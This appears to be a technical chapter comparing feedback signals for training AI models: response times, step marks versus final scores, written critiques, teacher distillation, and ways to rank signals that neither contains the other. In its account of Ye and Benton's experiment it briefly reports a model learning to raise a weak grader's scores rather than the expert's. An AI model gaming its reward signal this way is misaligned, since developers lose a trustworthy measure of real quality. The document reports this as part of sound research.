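Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap $r$. If the boundaries are at $+1$ and $-1$, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 2$, and the average decision time is $\tanh(r)/r$. Write $Y = 1$ if the person chooses the first option and $Y = -1$ otherwise, and $T$ for the decision time. Then

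$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

If the gap between two options grows from 2 to 4, the better option's share of choices rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the average response time nearly halves, from 0.48 to 0.25. Estimating a gap of 4 to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 75,000 choices without response times, or about 400 with them. For a gap of 0.5, it would take 127 choices without times or 108 with them, so the times hardly help. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong.

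A typical dataset has only one response time for each pair, so the developer has to predict the average time from other pairs, and errors in that prediction could distort the reward. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss function in which small prediction errors have no first-order effect on the estimated reward. They proved that, for rewards linear in known features, the error of their estimate grows polynomially with the size of the rewards, whereas it grows exponentially with choices alone.

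These results depend on the psychological model, which may not suit long answers. The recorded time includes reading, and people read at different speeds. Response time may also depend more on how easy a difference is to see than on how much it matters. A labeller can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a dose, so response times could make the ranking in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example worse.

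*ResponseRank* handles differences between people by comparing response times only within groups, such as one labeller's judgements. It ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. With simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It performed poorly with real response times from 227 crowdworkers who compared answers from language models. The workers also had to grade and explain their preferences, which may have obscured the time they took to choose.

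The same experiment tried two other measures of strength. Using grades of "slight" or "clear" raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement roughly measures the choice rate for a pair, so the most useful evidence of strength in this dataset came from repeated choices. To collect that evidence, a developer who normally buys one label per pair would have to pay for four.

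## Do marks on each step or written criticism contain more than a final score?

Ratings, comparisons and prices usually apply to a whole answer. Marks on each step take longer to collect, because an evaluator has to read and judge every step, so a developer will want to know what they add. Suppose a run has $H$ steps, step $h$ has a true reward $r_h$, and the final score is the sum:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$$

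A developer who knows the step rewards can add them up to get the total. Adding is a garbling, so in this case process feedback contains outcome feedback. The reverse is false for a single run, because a total of 1 over two steps could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. A developer can't tell from that total which of the two steps to change.

### Working out the steps from several totals

The developer loses much less when several runs share steps. Suppose three runs of a coding agent each use two of three steps, worth $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the totals are

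$$a+b=1,\qquad a+c=2,\qquad b+c=1$$

Adding the equations gives $2(a+b+c)=4$, so the three steps are worth 2 together. Subtracting each total from 2 gives $c=1$, $b=0$ and $a=1$. The developer has recovered every step reward from totals alone, provided each step is worth the same in every run.

Errors in the scores add only a little to the disadvantage of totals here. If each total has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate of $a$ has an error of about $0.87\sigma$. If each step were marked separately with the same error, the three runs would give two marks for $a$, and their average would have an error of about $0.71\sigma$. A developer with only totals needs 1.5 times as many runs to match that precision.

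For some sets of runs, the total scores can't determine the reward for each step. If every run starts with $a$ or $b$ and ends with $c$ or $d$, potential shaping can subtract 1 from the reward for both final steps and add 1 to the reward for both starting steps without changing any total. This does no harm, so the developer doesn't need the true step rewards, only ones that add up correctly on the runs a new policy would produce.

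### The price of having only totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved how much data this takes. A developer has $n$ recorded runs from an old policy $\pi_0$, each with only a total score between 0 and 1. The developer also has a list $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, and picks the one whose step rewards add up closest to the recorded totals, in squared error. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total of a new policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average total according to the fitted rewards. If the list includes the true reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

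$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; K\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $K$ is a fixed constant.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the data needed for a given error |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of recorded runs | Halving the error takes four times as many |
| $H$ | Number of steps in a run | Doubling it takes eight times as many runs, if $C(\pi)$ stays the same |
| $\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert$ | Number of candidate reward functions | Squaring it roughly doubles the runs needed |
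| $\delta$ | Allowed chance that the bound fails | Enters only through a logarithm |
| $C(\pi)$ | How well the recorded runs cover the new policy's steps | The runs needed grow in proportion |

$C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of the probability that the new policy reaches the pair to the probability that the old policy did. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two options at each, and the situation is just the number of the step. The old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first option, so the probability of each action the new policy takes rises from 1/2 to 1, and $C(\pi)=2$. The old policy produced the new policy's whole run with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million. A proof that required this whole run to be in the data would therefore need around a million recorded runs, but each of its steps appears in about half of them.

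Jia and colleagues showed that when errors in the fitted rewards cancel in the recorded totals, they usually nearly cancel under a new policy too. For example, the fit might value one step too high by 1 and a later step too low by 1, which would match every recorded total but misjudge a new policy that took only the first step. Such cases are limited because, in a situation that many recorded runs pass through, what happens next depends only on the situation, so the data combine different ways of reaching it with the same range of continuations. If the error accumulated on the way there varied from run to run, the later errors could not cancel all of it, and some totals would fit badly. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly constant in any common situation, and the error afterwards must be nearly its opposite. A new policy that passes through the situation picks up both errors, so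 they nearly cancel. Situations where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy reaches them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often as the recorded runs do.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than process feedback, up to a polynomial factor in the length of the run. Even with step rewards, the number of runs has to grow in proportion to $C(\pi)$ in the worst case. A polynomial factor can still be large, since $H^3$ is 8,000 for 20 steps, but this is an upper limit and the actual factor may be far smaller. If evaluators compare whole runs instead of scoring them, the error bound grows by a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. Large reward gaps had the same exponential effect when evaluators compared single answers.

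The theorem helps less with language models than it first appears to, because a model's situation is normally all the text so far. Two answers that differ in their first word therefore never share a later situation, and covering the situation at the last word means covering the whole answer, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. In the example with 20 steps, $C(\pi)$ would rise from 2 to about a million if each situation included a record of the earlier choices. A reward model may still generalise between similar steps in different answers, but the bound does not account for this.

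### Making step marks out of final checks

Developers can also produce step marks without anyone reading the steps. They restart the system from each step many times and count how often the final result is correct. These marks come entirely from final checks on the extra runs.

Suppose a coding agent can either patch an old function or rewrite it. After a patch, the current policy succeeds 80% of the time, and no next step improves on that. After a rewrite, it succeeds only 20% of the time because it usually picks a poor next step, although the right one would guarantee success. The best plan is to rewrite and then take the right step. If the developer rewards each step with the current policy's success rate after that step, patching earns $0.8+0.8=1.6$ over two steps and the best plan earns only $0.2+1=1.2$, so training favours patching.

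The advantage of a step is the policy's success rate just after the step minus its success rate just before. If the current policy patches, both steps of patching have an advantage of 0. The best plan's first step has an advantage of $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ and its second has $1-0.2=0.8$. These add up to 0.2, the plan's true lead over patching. Jia and colleagues proved that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original rewards. Using success rates as step rewards can lead to a much worse policy, which in their counterexample falls at least 1/3 short of the best on a scale from 0 to 1.

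### When the system has to find its own data

The theorem covers recorded runs. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system that chooses its own runs and sees only their totals. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, ignoring logarithms. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single ideal dataset could cover the steps of every policy. This is within a factor of about $H$ of what a standard algorithm needs with step rewards. The algorithm has to fit the rewards and the plan together. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a system which fits a reward model first, and then explores according to it, can get stuck where its runs teach it nothing, and may never find a good policy.

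They also found problems with only two steps where the gap is exponential. In these problems, the system is given the exact rules for how its actions lead to new situations, and the rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough. With totals, any algorithm that gets within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least 3/4 needs a number of runs that grows as $e^{cd}$, for some constant $c$.

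A simplified case shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose an agent chooses a direction in a 100-dimensional space by setting 100 dials. Let $x$ measure how closely this direction matches a hidden best one, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for a perfect match. The reward is $x$ for the first step and $\max(0,\,x-0.5)-x$ for the second. A developer who sees both rewards learns $x$ from the first step, and can find the hidden direction in 100 runs by turning one dial at a time. The total reward is $\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, which is zero for all but about one direction in 20 million, so a developer who sees only totals gets zeros until a guess happens to fall close enough to the hidden direction.

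This doesn't contradict the other results. No dataset of reasonable size covers all the directions, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is exponentially large. The developer with step rewards avoids this problem because the first reward changes steadily with every dial, and that pattern isn't visible in the sum.

### Marking the steps of mathematical solutions

The best-known experiment on step marks is now mainly of historical interest. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, making about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these marks and another to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the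 solutions. Instead, each reward model scored many candidate solutions to each test problem, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring solution had the right final answer.

The reward model trained on step marks picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The one trained on outcomes did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and the step-trained model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from newer exams, the scores were 72.9% with step marks, 63.8% with outcomes and 61.3% for the majority vote. The lead of step marks over outcomes ranged from 4 points on the AMC competitions to 18 on calculus.

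The outcome training set was about ten times as large as the step training set, which concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human markers. On the same solutions, step marks beat outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large reward model also beat labels from checking the final answer, because the check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

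The marks stopped at the first mistake, so for a correct solution they contain the same information as a verdict that every step is right, and for an incorrect one they add the location of that mistake. This extra information improved the reward model considerably. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such gap between step marks and outcomes comes from the training methods, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. But their theorem gives little assurance for text, and a fixed budget may run out long before a reward model learns from final scores where mistakes usually occur.

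Results since then favour step marks for ranking solutions. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model must chain together tools such as a search engine, a calculator and Python. They trained some reward models on step marks and others on outcomes, with labels supplied by a language model. The step-trained models chose a run with the right answer more often, by 19% for runs from a base model and 11% for runs from a fine-tuned one. As in the 2023 experiment, the reward models only ranked finished runs.

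In training, checks of the final answer have worked very well. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as evidence that a model can learn directly from outcomes. Checking also takes almost no work when the answer is a number or a program with tests. The main weakness of these checks is on hard problems. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out that a model trained by comparing several attempts at the same problem learns nothing when all attempts succeed or all fail. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 66% of the time. Step marks could still distinguish an attempt that went wrong at the end from one that went wrong immediately.

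### Why human step marks don't contain the final check

The argument that process feedback contains outcome feedback relied on true step rewards that add up to the final score, but human marks only show whether a step looks correct to the evaluator. A solution can consist entirely of correct steps and never reach an answer, and an evaluator can miss a mistake that makes the answer wrong.

Lightman and colleagues used this fact to collect better data. They sent human markers solutions that their current step-trained reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Checking the final answers showed that the reward model had misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, which its own step marks could not have revealed.

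Feedback on steps and a final score can each lack information that the other contains, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an evaluator flags a faulty step in 80% of solutions with wrong answers and never flags a solution with a right answer. An automatic check of the answer is correct 99% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| | Some step flagged | No step flagged | Check passes | Check fails |
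|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answer wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A flag proves that the answer is wrong, which no garbling of the check can do. But a pass on the check is 99 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, while a solution without flags is only 5 times as likely. No rule applied to the marks can match a pass as evidence that the answer is right, so neither signal contains the other.

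Real evaluators also flag some correct steps, and these errors add up over a long solution. If an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, 18% of flawless solutions with 10 steps get at least one flag, as do 64% of those with 50 steps. Models make such errors too. Nath and colleagues asked 16 language models to choose between a faulty step and a human's correction of it. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, chose the correction 80% of the time and GPT-4 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models are probably better at this, but any errors they still make add up in the same way.

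A check of the final answer is much weaker evidence if the developer cares about valid reasoning and not just right answers. Where the check takes little effort, the obvious choice is to use it together with step marks or written criticism.

### When written criticism contains a score

Written criticism contains a score only if some rule can derive that score from the text alone. In the opening example, a reviewer wrote that the median function mishandles lists of even length. A developer can infer from this that a unit test with four numbers will fail, but not that the programmer gave the code a 6. A review that only suggested clearer variable names wouldn't show whether the function works.

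*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie et al., 2025) develops a theory of what a learner can gain from written feedback. The learner tries an action and reads a comment on it, but never sees the reward. It has a list of hypotheses, each a description of the task that fixes the reward of every action. A verifier gives each hypothesis a penalty $\ell$ between 0 and 1 for how badly it conflicts with the comment. Like a unit test, the verifier can rule out a hypothesis but can't prove it true.

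Let $\eta$ be the true hypothesis, $\eta'$ a rival, and $o$ the comment on action $a$. The feedback is discriminative if there is a constant $C$ such that, for every rival and action,

$$\big(r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)\big)^2 \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')-\ell_{\min}\big]$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis gets for comments on $a$. If a rival assigns the action a different reward, the comments must contradict it on average, and must do so more strongly the larger the difference. A single comment may still leave the score unclear, so this condition is closer to the earlier test for unlimited data than to garbling. Xu and colleagues proved that when it holds, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards, according to a measure they call the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the longest list of actions for which feedback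 on the earlier ones still leaves the reward of the next one open.

Comments can also make learning far easier. In their main example, the learner has to find a hidden solution of $L$ steps, with $S$ options for each step:

| Feedback on an attempt | Growth of the measure | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $S \times L$ | 50 |
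| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 |

These figures leave out constant factors. A learner that is told only "right" or "wrong" has to search through whole sequences, like someone trying every code on a lock. If it is also told where the first mistake is, it can find the correct first step in at most 10 tries and move on to the second. With corrections, it learns a correct step from each attempt.

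Each kind of feedback in this example contains the ones above it, because there is only one right solution and the learner can compare its attempt with it. In general, a demonstration doesn't contain a score. For example, a developer who receives a correct median function from a programmer can't immediately tell from it whether a different function is also correct.

A comment that doesn't contain the score may be more useful than the score. If it names the best action but reveals nothing about rewards, the learner can take that action and stop. Yet the transfer eluder dimension, Xu and colleagues' measure of how hard a task is, is infinite in this case. They give this as a limitation of the measure, which can greatly overstate difficulty.

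The HELiX algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the comments so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. When a language model proposed and scored the hypotheses, HELiX beat ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if the initial hypotheses include the true one, the comments aren't systematically misleading and the learner interprets them correctly, which a language model may not do. The tests also involved no training, since the model only kept the comments in its prompt.

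### Training on criticism

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written feedback in training. Each sample of feedback contained an expert's long written assessment of an output and a score. The expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and in the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5.

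Expert feedback on every output would be too expensive, so a weaker grader, based on the model being trained, supplied the rewards. The researchers periodically collected new expert assessments and used them to improve the grader, either by writing a rubric for its prompt or by fine-tuning it. They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores.

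| Grader | Stories by Qwen3-8B | Plans by Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without expert feedback in its prompt or training | 8% | 39% |
| With rubrics based on the assessments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the experiment plans, the grader did no better with the rubrics than without them. Fine-tuning worked well in both settings. The most relevant test of whether written criticism contains more than a score compares graders fine-tuned on full assessments with graders fine-tuned only on the scores inside them. In the story setting, graders trained on scores alone soon stopped agreeing with the expert during training, and the model learned to raise the grader's scores rather than the expert's. The reasons behind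 a score evidently helped the grader judge stories unlike those it had seen.

The table counts samples, not the time experts spend on them. A human expert might need an hour to write an assessment but only a few minutes to give a score, so "10 times fewer" samples could save no time compared with using scores alone. The same expert model, Opus, also supplied the feedback and measured the results, so a story that only Opus rated higher would count as an improvement.

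### A teacher's probabilities for every word

A stronger model can also teach a weaker one. At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with this list of probabilities can sample a token from it. Sampling is a garbling, so the list contains all the information in a sampled token. The reverse is false because a single sampled token doesn't reveal the probabilities. To generate a whole answer this way, the developer needs the teacher's list at every point the answer reaches, which in practice means having access to the teacher.

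Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a method that uses less than the full list. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The reward for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. The teacher's probability of 0.05 shows that it would rarely have written that token, but not what it would have written instead.

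A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reinforcement learning provides $O(1)$ bits per episode, an amount that doesn't grow with the episode's length, while distillation provides $O(N)$ bits for an answer of $N$ tokens. The reinforcement learning estimate assumes a single reward per episode with a fixed number of possible values. A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit, and only about 0.29 bits if the model passes 5% of the time. The distillation estimate describes how the information grows with $N$ and was not measured. It requires each additional token to add a similar amount of new information on average, but much of a typical answer is predictable to both the teacher and student models.

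To measure the difference, the researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation in total, partly because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. An answer of 2,000 tokens receives 2,000 teacher values but only one final score, so the gain in speed was much smaller than the increase in the number of values.

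The comparison also starts after reinforcement learning has done the hard part of discovering a good way to solve the problems, which the student only has to copy. Distillation saves this work only if a suitable teacher already exists, but the savings can then be large. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the Qwen team's own figures for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 67.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 hours of distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Thinking Machines Lab's replication of this recipe as independent confirmation that it is efficient. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, from Apple, cautions that it remains unclear when a teacher's signal helps or harms, and that the best choice of teacher may differ between tokens.

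The teacher's probabilities show what the teacher would write, which is only indirect evidence of what is correct. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student calculated how many ice cubes were in a frying pan without accounting for melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the phrases that began the mistaken calculation, but it didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. If the teacher had also failed to account for melting, it would have given high probabilities to the whole solution, and only a check of the final answer would have exposed the mistake. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that adding a reward for the final result to the token rewards could help, but leaves this to future research.

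## How can signals be compared when neither contains the other?

In many pairs of signals, such as marks on each step and a check of the final answer, neither contains the other. A developer choosing between two such signals needs some other way to compare them.

Suppose half of a coding agent's programs are good and half are bad, and the developer can use one of two checkers. The cautious checker never flags a good program but catches only half of the bad ones. The balanced checker is right 80% of the time on good and bad programs alike.

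| | Cautious: flag | Cautious: no flag | Balanced: flag | Balanced: no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program good | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Program bad | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Belief that the program is good | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Only the balanced checker can raise the developer's belief to 0.80, and only the cautious one can lower it to 0. Neither checker's signal contains the other's, because garbling a signal can't widen the range of beliefs it produces.

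### Bits and payoffs

The most common single number for comparing signals is mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the truth. The uncertainty of a belief $p$ is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the developer is certain. The cautious checker leaves no uncertainty about the quarter of programs it flags and 0.92 bits about the rest, for an average of 0.69, so it carries 0.31 bits. The balanced checker always leaves 0.72 bits, so it carries 0.28.

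The cautious checker therefore carries more information, but it is worse at sorting programs. A developer who treats every flagged program as bad and every other program as good will be right 75% of the time with the cautious checker and 80% with the balanced one. The two measures rank the checkers differently because certainty reduces entropy a lot, and the cautious checker provides certainty for a quarter of programs. Sorting depends only on which side of 0.5 the developer's belief falls.

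Mutual information is the right measure for one kind of decision, in which the developer states a probability that each program is good and receives a penalty of $-\log_2$ of the probability they gave to the truth. The mutual information, in bits, is the average amount by which the signal reduces that penalty. The information in two signals together is the information in one plus whatever the other adds to it. A signal that contains another always carries at least as many bits, but the checkers show that a signal can carry more bits than another without containing it.

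The ranking by bits also depends on how common bad programs are. If 90% of programs are bad, the balanced checker provides 0.105 bits and the cautious one 0.093. The ranking by accuracy can change too, for example if the developer runs each checker twice and its errors are independent. The cautious checker then misses a quarter of the bad programs, so sorting is right 87.5% of the time. Sorting with two balanced verdicts is still right 80% of the time, because a second verdict that disagrees with the first only creates a tie.

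A developer who knows what the signal is for can compare payoffs directly. Suppose publishing a good program earns 1, publishing a bad one loses $L$, and discarding a program earns nothing. Publishing every program the checker doesn't flag earns an average of $0.5 - 0.25L$ per program with the cautious checker and $0.4 - 0.1L$ with the balanced one. If $L = 0.5$, the cautious checker is better, at 0.375 against 0.35. If $L = 1$, the balanced one is better, at 0.30 against 0.25. If $L = 3$, the developer should discard even the programs the cautious checker passes, so that checker is worthless, while publishing what the balanced one passes still earns 0.10.

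These payoffs are in the same units as the checkers' prices, which makes the choice easy. But the developer has to know the payoffs and the share of bad programs in advance, and developers often use labels in ways they hadn't planned when they bought them.

*Algebraic Properties of Blackwell's Order and A Cardinal Measure of Informativeness* (Kosenko, 2021) proposes measuring the distance between a signal's table and the table of a perfect signal, which can be calculated without specifying a decision or a prior. With two truths and two signal values, this distance is the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.5 for the cautious checker and 0.4 for the balanced one. That is twice the share of programs each checker gets wrong when half the programs are bad, so the measure implicitly assumes an even prior. The paper also states that for larger tables a signal is never further from perfect than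 its garblings, but this can fail with four truths. Suppose a checker always recognises bug type 1, but recognises each of three other types only half the time and otherwise reports type 1. Its distance is 1.5. If the developer randomly changes 30% of the "type 1" reports to one of the other types, the distance falls to 1.35, even though the new signal is a garbling of the original.

Any single score, even one that never contradicts containment, must rank one of our two checkers above the other or rank them equal. By Blackwell's theorem, each checker is strictly better for some decision, so any such ranking will be wrong for at least one decision.

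### How closely one signal can imitate another

Instead of asking which checker is better, the developer can ask how much they might lose by using one in place of the other. The statistician Lucien Le Cam measured this in 1964 with a quantity called the deficiency. As *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) explains it, a person who sees signal $A$ tries to imitate signal $B$, and may randomise after seeing $A$. The deficiency is the error that remains after the best imitation:

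$$\delta(A,B)=\min_M\ \max_i\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\big|(AM)_{ik}-B_{ik}\big|$$

Here $M$ is a recipe for garbling $A$. For each truth $i$, the sum measures how far the imitation's probabilities are from $B$'s, and the maximum picks the truth where the imitation is worst. If $A$ contains $B$, the deficiency is zero. A computer can find the deficiency with nearly the same linear program that checks for containment.

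To imitate the balanced checker, the developer should keep all of the cautious checker's flags and also flag a random third of the programs it passes. This flags 33% of good programs instead of 20%, and 67% of bad ones instead of 80%, so the deficiency is 0.13. To imitate the cautious checker, the developer should keep a random half of the balanced checker's flags. This flags 10% of good programs instead of 0%, and 40% of bad ones instead of 50%, so the deficiency is 0.10.

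Le Cam's theorem, presented in the survey *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016), uses these errors to bound the lost payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, a developer with $A$ can get within $\delta(A,B)$ of the payoff they would have got with $B$, whatever the decision and the prior. A gap in payoff between the signals therefore sets a minimum for the deficiency, and *The Le Cam distance* (2016) uses this to prove that certain experiments can't imitate each other well.

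Sorting programs already reaches both limits for the two checkers. If a third of programs are good, the developer sorts 80% correctly with the balanced checker and 67% with the cautious one, a difference of 0.13. If 80% are good, the developer sorts 90% correctly with the cautious checker and 80% with the balanced one, a difference of 0.10. The two are equally accurate when 60% of programs are good.

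A developer who knows the prior can get tighter limits. *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem for a fixed prior, which means averaging the errors across the possible truths instead of taking the worst one. If half of the programs are good, the deficiencies fall to 0.10 and 0.06.

Deficiency can also show that one signal nearly contains another. Neither the unit tests nor the programmer's three-band score from the opening section contains the other, but the tests can imitate the score with an error of only 0.05, while the score imitates the tests with an error of 0.13. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing the score with the tests therefore lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.05. The tests are probably the better purchase unless the score is much cheaper or the developer has in mind a decision for which the score is more useful.

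The limit scales with the range of the payoffs, so it is less useful when one mistake causes a very large loss. If the developer loses 20 by publishing a bad program, the range is 21, and the limit on the loss from replacing the balanced checker with the cautious one rises to 2.8 per program. The real loss in the publishing example is zero, because neither checker has any value with those payoffs.

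### Training on faulty labels

So far the developer has used each verdict to judge the program it describes. Developers also use verdicts as labels for training classifiers and reward models, where errors can average out over many examples. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) studies how much data this takes, to help people decide which datasets to buy.

Their method replaces the usual loss with a corrected one whose average over the checker's errors equals the true loss. Suppose the true loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an incorrect one. The corrected losses for the two checkers are:

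| Prediction | Cautious: flag | Cautious: no flag | Balanced: flag | Balanced: no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program good | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| Program bad | −1 | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

For example, if a program is bad and the classifier predicts "good", the cautious checker flags it half the time, so the corrected loss averages $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, which equals the true loss.

The correction matters most for the cautious checker. Suppose 60% of the programs that use a certain library are bad, but the cautious checker flags only 30% of the programs that use it. A classifier trained on the raw labels would predict that such programs are good. With the corrected losses, predicting "good" has an average loss of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ and predicting "bad" has an average loss of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so the classifier correctly learns to predict "bad". The method works whenever different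 mixes of good and bad programs always produce different mixes of labels, but the developer has to know the error rates.

van Rooyen and Williamson proved that the error from having limited data shrinks at the same rate as with clean labels, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels. What changes is a factor equal to the size of the largest corrected loss. This factor is 2 for the cautious checker and 4/3 for the balanced one. To get the same guarantee as with clean labels, the developer needs the square of the factor times as many labels, which is 4 times as many from the cautious checker and 1.78 times as many from the balanced one. Their rule for buying data is to multiply the price of a label by the squared factor and start with the lowest result. The developer should therefore buy balanced labels unless they cost more than 2.25 times as much as cautious ones.

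The rule compares guarantees, though, and these can exaggerate the difference. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss doesn't change which classifier is best, but it raises the break-even price ratio from 2.25 to 3.24. We can work out the real difference in a simple case, where the developer only wants to know whether more than half of the programs using a library are bad, and the true share is close to half. Matching the precision of clean labels then takes 3 times as many cautious labels or 2.78 times as many balanced ones, so the balanced labels are worth only about 8% more. The rule is a reasonable starting point when prices are very different, but a small pilot would be better evidence when they are close.

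### When the choice of action affects the feedback

Some decisions also determine what the developer will learn. For example, if users report whether published programs work, the developer learns nothing about the programs it discards. Researchers call such problems partial monitoring, because the person choosing may not see how good each choice was.

They measure performance by regret, the total loss compared with always making the best single choice in hindsight. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted nearly all problems with two possible outcomes into four classes by how fast the smallest achievable regret grows, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for any finite number of actions and outcomes. To illustrate the classes, suppose that publishing a bad program and discarding a good one both cost 1:

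| Class | Growth of regret over $n$ decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Every program is good, so publishing is always best |
| Easy | $\sqrt{n}$ | Users report whether each published program works |
| Hard | $n^{2/3}$ | Only a review shows whether a program works, and each review costs more than 0.5 |
| Hopeless | $n$ | Nothing the developer can do shows whether a program works |

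These rates leave out constants and, for easy problems, logarithmic factors. Over a million decisions, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000 and $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000. To cut the average regret per decision to a tenth, the developer needs 100 times as many decisions for an easy problem and 1,000 times as many for a hard one.

According to *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), the difference between easy and hard problems is roughly whether the action that provides information incurs a small or large loss. In the example, the dividing line is a loss of 0.5 per review. If the loss is 0.3, reviewing is the best choice whenever the chance that a program is bad is between 30% and 70%, so the developer gathers information without giving up anything on that program. If the loss is 0.6, guessing is always better than reviewing for that one program, so the developer has to accept a greater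 loss now to make better guesses later.

This classification shows that a signal's price can affect how quickly a developer learns, as well as how much of the signal they can afford. But it is too coarse to rank the two checkers. If the developer used either one as an expensive review, they could eventually work out how many programs are bad from the share of programs flagged, and regret would grow as $n^{2/3}$ with both. The results also cover only finite sets of actions, and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes the full classification for continuous action sets as an open question.

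### Which question to ask next

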